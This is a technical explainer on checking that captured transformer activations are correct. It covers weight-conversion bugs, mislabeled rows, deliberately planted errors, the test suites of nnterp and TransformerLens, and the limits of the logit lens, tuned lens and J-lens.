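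**Wrong weights.** *Prove It's Right*, a tutorial from the chip company Tenstorrent, describes a small language model trained in one library and converted to Hugging Face format. The converted model loaded without errors, and its embedding and unembedding shared weights as intended. The entropy of its predictions was 4.75 nats, far below the 10.37 of a uniform guess, and it wrote a fluent children's story. But its loss on held-out text was 3.20, compared with 1.88 during training.

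The two libraries paired different coordinates when applying rotary position embeddings. All the capture checks in the table would have passed on this model, because its activations were consistent with its own wrong logits. The bug showed up only in a comparison with the loss recorded during training. The gap of 1.3 nats was well outside the noise. The loss varied by about 0.29 nats between text windows, so an average over eight windows had a standard error of about 0.1 nats.

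Token-by-token log probabilities from the intended model are a more sensitive reference than an average loss. A researcher can save them for a few fixed texts and compare new outputs against them whenever they load the model. A checksum of the weight file can detect a wrong download but not an incorrect conversion. Comparing a wrapper with the Hugging Face model won't reveal faulty weights if both load the same ones.

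A model given a prompt in the wrong format, such as a bare question to a chat model or a prompt without the usual start token, still produces valid activations. According to TransformerLens, failures in its text-generation test usually come from tokenizer settings, such as the start token, the padding side or the chat template. These settings can differ between models with the same architecture, so copying them from a related model is unsafe.

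The best test is to save the token IDs from the run that produced the behaviour under study and check that the capture run uses exactly the same ones. Without that record, decoding a few prompts with their special tokens visible will show a missing or duplicated start token.

**Mismatched labels.** If a script sorts prompts by length for faster batching but leaves the labels in the original order, the activations are correct but are paired with other prompts' labels. A complete shuffle lowers a probe's accuracy to chance, which is easy to notice, but the error is harder to see when only some labels are wrong. For example, if a probe is 90% accurate on balanced data and 10% of the labels are random, its measured accuracy is 0.9 × 90% + 0.1 × 50% = 86%.

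The effect of shifting the labels by one row depends on the order of the statements. With 500 true statements followed by 500 false ones, the shift changes one label at the boundary and at most one at the end of the list. If true and false statements alternate, the shift reverses nearly every label. A probe trained and tested on the reversed labels will be as accurate as before, but its direction will point from true to false.

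Storing a row identifier and the token IDs with every activation prevents this. To test an existing file, the researcher can pick a few rows at random, rerun their prompts, and compare the new activations with the stored ones. The researcher then has to look up the labels by identifier, not by row number.

The embedding matrix can also be used to identify which token a script captured. In a model with rotary positions, the residual entering the first block depends only on the token at that position. If the script saves this vector with the same indexing code as the other captures, its match in the embedding matrix identifies the token. (In GPT-2, the position embedding has to be subtracted first, and in Gemma, the embedding's scale factor has to be accounted for.) If the match is a padding token, the position is wrong. Many prompts end with the same token, so identifying the prompt requires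 a position where they differ.

### Planting a known error

A passing check means little if it would have passed anyway. To find out, a researcher can damage a capture on purpose and see which checks fail. Tenstorrent's tutorial does this with the model's weights and measures the increase in held-out loss from a baseline of 1.84:

| Planted error | Increase in loss (nats) |
|---|---|
| Keys and values split in the wrong order | 5.75 |
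| Key-value heads repeated in the wrong order | 1.88 |
| Wrong rotary pairing | 1.29 |
| Wrong query layout in one layer | 0.69 |
| The MLP's gate and value matrices swapped | 0.43 |
| Two RMSNorm layers swapped | 0.0000 |

A test that allows a difference of 0.2 nats would catch all of these errors except the swapped norms. Swapping the norms had no effect because a training bug had left every gain at exactly 1. After the developers retrained the model so that the gains differed, swapping norms raised the loss by 0.0065 in one case and 0.0018 in another, still far too little to fail the test.

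Capture checks can have similar blind spots, so the test data has to make the planted error visible. Rolling a batch of identical prompts by one place changes nothing, for example, and so does normalising twice when every gain is 1. Useful errors to plant include:

- moving every residual one place along the layer list
- replacing one prompt's residual with another's, using `torch.roll(h, 1, dims=0)`
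- removing `clone()` from the capture hook
- hooking the MLP instead of the block
- shifting the saved token position by one

The results should match the coverage table. If the test passes despite an error that the table marks as caught, the test code probably takes both sides of the comparison from the same tensor.

The tests for errors outside the run also need to be tried on planted errors. Loading the base version of a chat model should make the log-probability comparison fail, deleting the start token should make the token comparison fail, and shifting the labels should make the identifier lookup fail.

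Varying the size of a planted error shows how sensitive a check is. A capture multiplied by 1.1 should clearly fail the component-sum check. Multiplying a bf16 tensor by 1.001 and rounding back to bf16 changes nothing, because 0.1% of a value is always less than half the gap between adjacent bf16 values. A check in bf16 therefore can't detect a uniform scaling error this small at any tolerance.

### The order in which to run the checks

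A single hooked run can supply the captures for several checks, so most of them need few extra forward passes:

| Step | Extra forward passes |
|---|---|
| Print the token IDs, row identifiers and hooked module names | 0 |
| Run the four-run no-op comparison with the study's real capture hooks | 4 |
| Check shapes and hook counters, then run logit recovery and the component sum on those captures | 0 |
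| Patch the whole stream at an early, a middle and a late block | 4 |
| Compare log probabilities with the reference model or a saved record | 1 or 2 |

The no-op comparison comes before the other numerical tests because it shows whether results should match bit for bit. The whole-stream patch needs one run to capture prompt B and one patched run for each of the three blocks. It catches everything in the table that identity patching catches, so identity patching is mainly useful when the whole-stream patch fails. If writing back the prompt's own stream works but writing in another prompt's stream doesn't, the hook may be on the wrong tensor, or some information may bypass the stream.

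Patching tests need a separate run for each block. If one run writes back the captures for all blocks, each write replaces whatever the earlier blocks produced, so the final logits depend only on the last block's capture. The other captures could be wrong without changing the logits.

Mishra, Sharma and Kumar (2026), in *Confidence Without Cause*, report that a forward pass on short physics problems took 0.343 seconds for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and 0.403 seconds for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. At the slower speed, the eight passes for the no-op comparison and the three patches would take about three seconds. They also estimated that storing activations from every layer of both models could take up to 1.57 terabytes, so it makes sense to run the checks before a full capture.

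Memory can be a bigger constraint than time when comparing two models. According to TransformerLens' `transformer_lens.tools.model_registry.verify_models` module, comparing a model with its Hugging Face version requires enough memory for two copies, which would be 64 GB for an 8-billion-parameter model in fp32. Saving the reference logits to disk and loading the models one at a time avoids holding both copies in memory.

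### What published validation records cover

#### nnterp

Dumas' nnterp runs tests whenever someone loads a model. According to Dumas, the tests check that module outputs have the expected shapes, attention probabilities sum to 1, interventions change the output, and "layer skip operations preserve causality". The intervention test catches a write hook that never fires, and the shape test catches the change from tuples to tensors in transformers 4.54.

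These tests don't cover most of the errors in the coverage table. A shape test can't distinguish the residual stream from attention or MLP outputs, because all three have the same shape. Attention probabilities sum to 1 in every layer, so checking their sum can't detect a shifted layer. Dumas calls the tests "sanity checks rather than formal correctness guarantees" and warns that subtle bugs in module identification may remain.

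The nnterp documentation, *Model Validation & Testing*, describes a model from an untested architecture as "probably working correctly" if it loads successfully. That may be fair for nnterp's own access to the model, but the tests don't check what a researcher's script does with the activations afterwards. According to the documentation, some tests also don't run if the user sets `allow_dispatch=False` to delay loading the weights, so a model can load successfully without passing every test.

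#### TransformerLens

TransformerLens compares actual values as well as shapes. TransformerLens' *transformer_lens.benchmarks.main_benchmark module* describes the tests in phases, of which the first four run by default:

| Phase | Test |
|---|---|
| 1 | TransformerBridge against the Hugging Face model |
| 2 | TransformerBridge against HookedTransformer, with unprocessed weights |
| 3 | The same comparison with processed weights |
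| 4 | Generated text, which GPT-2 Medium scores for legibility |

TransformerLens' `transformer_lens.benchmarks.component_benchmark` module compares the attention, MLP and embedding outputs with Hugging Face's, using a default tolerance of 1e-4. This directly tests whether the wrapper's components compute the right values, which summing the components within one model can't do. Optional phases of the benchmarks test the weight-processing steps and multimodal models.

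Other tests are weaker. TransformerLens' *transformer_lens.benchmarks.hook_structure module* checks that hooks exist, fire and return tensors of a compatible shape, but doesn't compare their values. Some attention hooks stay empty unless the user enables a setting. TransformerLens' *transformer_lens.benchmarks.hook_registration module* turns on each such setting but requires a capture from only one layer, so a hook that works in only one block of a 32-block model could pass.

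Phase 4 is the only default phase likely to catch a wrong prompt format, because the other phases give both models the same input. It can't confirm that the model is correct, though, since Tenstorrent's converted model also wrote fluent text.

#### A study's own record

Few studies publish a validation record for their captures, but Mishra and colleagues do. They gave models physics problems with an irrelevant detail, such as the floor area of the laboratory, and measured how much changing it lowered the probability of the correct answer. They then trained probes to predict from the residual stream which problems would be affected. An appendix lists the checks they ran first:

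| Model | Effect of a test patch | Checks passed |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 30.55 logits | Extraction, patching, determinism |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 25.72 logits | Extraction, patching, determinism |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | Not applicable | Log probability, determinism |

Effects of 30.55 and 25.72 show that the patches reached the output, but a patch on the wrong tensor can also change the logits. The record doesn't give the layer, the prompts or the expected change, so readers can't tell from these effects whether the right tensor was patched. If the test patched the whole stream, publishing the difference between the two unpatched runs would let readers check both numbers.

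The paper's main text states that the researchers validated extraction, patching and determinism for each model, but the appendix lists neither extraction nor patching for DeepSeek. The paper still reports a DeepSeek probe at layer 44 and an experiment in which removing attention heads had little effect. Without a patching test, it is hard to tell whether those heads matter little or the hook changed the wrong thing.

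The appendix also mentions an unresolved problem. DeepSeek normally writes its reasoning between special tags before answering, but it didn't produce the tags on the validation prompt, so the researchers couldn't confirm where their measurements fell relative to the reasoning. The appendix states that no result depends on this, yet the results section repeats the caveat beside its comparison of DeepSeek with Qwen. Determinism can't resolve the problem, because a model gives repeatable results on an unsuitable prompt too.

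The embedding test would be worth running on one of the Llama results. The study's probe for this model used the spread of activations across four versions of a problem, and it worked best at layer 0, which the paper describes as the token embeddings before any processing. If these vectors came from the last prompt token, as they did for DeepSeek, there should be no spread, because the versions differ only in the irrelevant detail and the printed examples end with the same token. The vectors may have come from the position of the detail, or "layer 0" may mean the output of the first block. The paper makes no monitoring claim for Llama, so its main results don't depend on this one.

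### Correct captures with an unreliable lens

Correctly captured activations can still give misleading logit lens readings. The lens leaves out everything that later blocks would add, so a reading from an earlier layer may not resemble anything the model uses, even if the final layer's reading matches the model's output exactly.

Belrose and colleagues (2023) found that the logit lens gave no interpretable predictions before layer 21 in their main example from GPT-Neo-2.7B. In BLOOM and OPT-125M, its top token was often the input token itself in more than half of the layers. When they averaged over many texts, the lens's predictions for GPT-Neo-2.7B differed from the model's output by 4 to 5 bits at most of the layers. By the same measure, the final outputs of two Pythia models of very different sizes differed by only 0.0068 bits.

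One cause is that later blocks may add roughly the same vector to the residual stream on every prompt. In the toy model, block 2 adds (−3, 1) + (1, 3) = (−2, 4). If it did so for every input, a lens on the output of block 1 would leave out this constant. For (3, 3), the lens would return logits of 2, 0.5 and 2.5, while the model outputs 0.4, 0.7 and 1.1. Adding (−2, 4) before the final norm would correct the lens's logits exactly. The tuned lens learns such a constant for each layer, along with a matrix that corrects for features changing direction between layers.

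A strange reading at layer 10 therefore has at least two possible causes, a faulty capture and the lens itself. If the component sum and the whole-stream patch pass at that layer, a faulty capture is much less likely, and the lens is the next thing to examine. A good first step is to try a tuned lens on the same activations, since it may recover a sensible prediction where the logit lens doesn't.

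The choice of lens can reverse a finding. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth? (2025)* found that the top-ranked tokens in early layers were mostly very common ones with the tuned lens, but mostly outside the 1,000 most common with the logit lens. The paper attributes the logit-lens result to that lens failing to decode early layers. This is plausible, because tokens picked at random from a vocabulary of 50,000 would fall outside the 1,000 most common 98% of the time.

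The tuned lens result is also open to interpretation. The lens is trained to match the model's final predictions, so when a residual contains little useful information, the lens gets the lowest loss by predicting common tokens. The paper tested whether this training bias explained the pattern and concluded that it didn't. Still, a common token at an early layer could mean either that the token is one of the model's candidate predictions at that layer or that the residual contains little information the lens can use.

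Other recent papers draw only limited conclusions from the lens. *The Latin Substrate* (2026), which studies how models choose between writing systems, uses only the last ten layers because readings from earlier layers can be poorly calibrated. It treats the lens as evidence that a token can be decoded from the residual, not that the token causes the model's answer. *PatchLens* (2026) adds that later layers may overwrite the top token at layer 10, and that the model may rely on information that never appears as a top token.

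*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, also calls the lens correlational. The survey's formula for the lens omits the final norm, so code that followed it literally would have an implementation error in addition to the lens's known limits.

Researchers at Anthropic proposed another correction in 2026, the Jacobian lens or J-lens, which multiplies the residual by a fitted matrix, J, before applying the logit lens. An informal replication on GPT-2 compared how highly each lens ranked the token that the model itself would predict next. It reported that the J-lens did worse than the logit lens at all 11 layers tested in GPT-2 small and at 22 of 23 in GPT-2 medium.

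The replication tested its code by setting J to the identity matrix, which gave exactly the logit lens, as it should. That test covers the norm and the unembedding, but it can't detect a transposed J, because the identity matrix is its own transpose. A separate test of the derivatives behind J also passed, with a relative error below one in a million.

The fit used 30 text sequences, and later 150, compared with about 1,000 in the original work. Leaving the first 32 positions out of the fit improved the J-lens's typical rank in early layers from about 8,300 to about 400, but the logit lens still did better. The logit lens is hard to beat on GPT-2, where Belrose and colleagues found that it works reasonably well. BLOOM or GPT-Neo would be a better test of whether J corrects the problem it was designed to correct.
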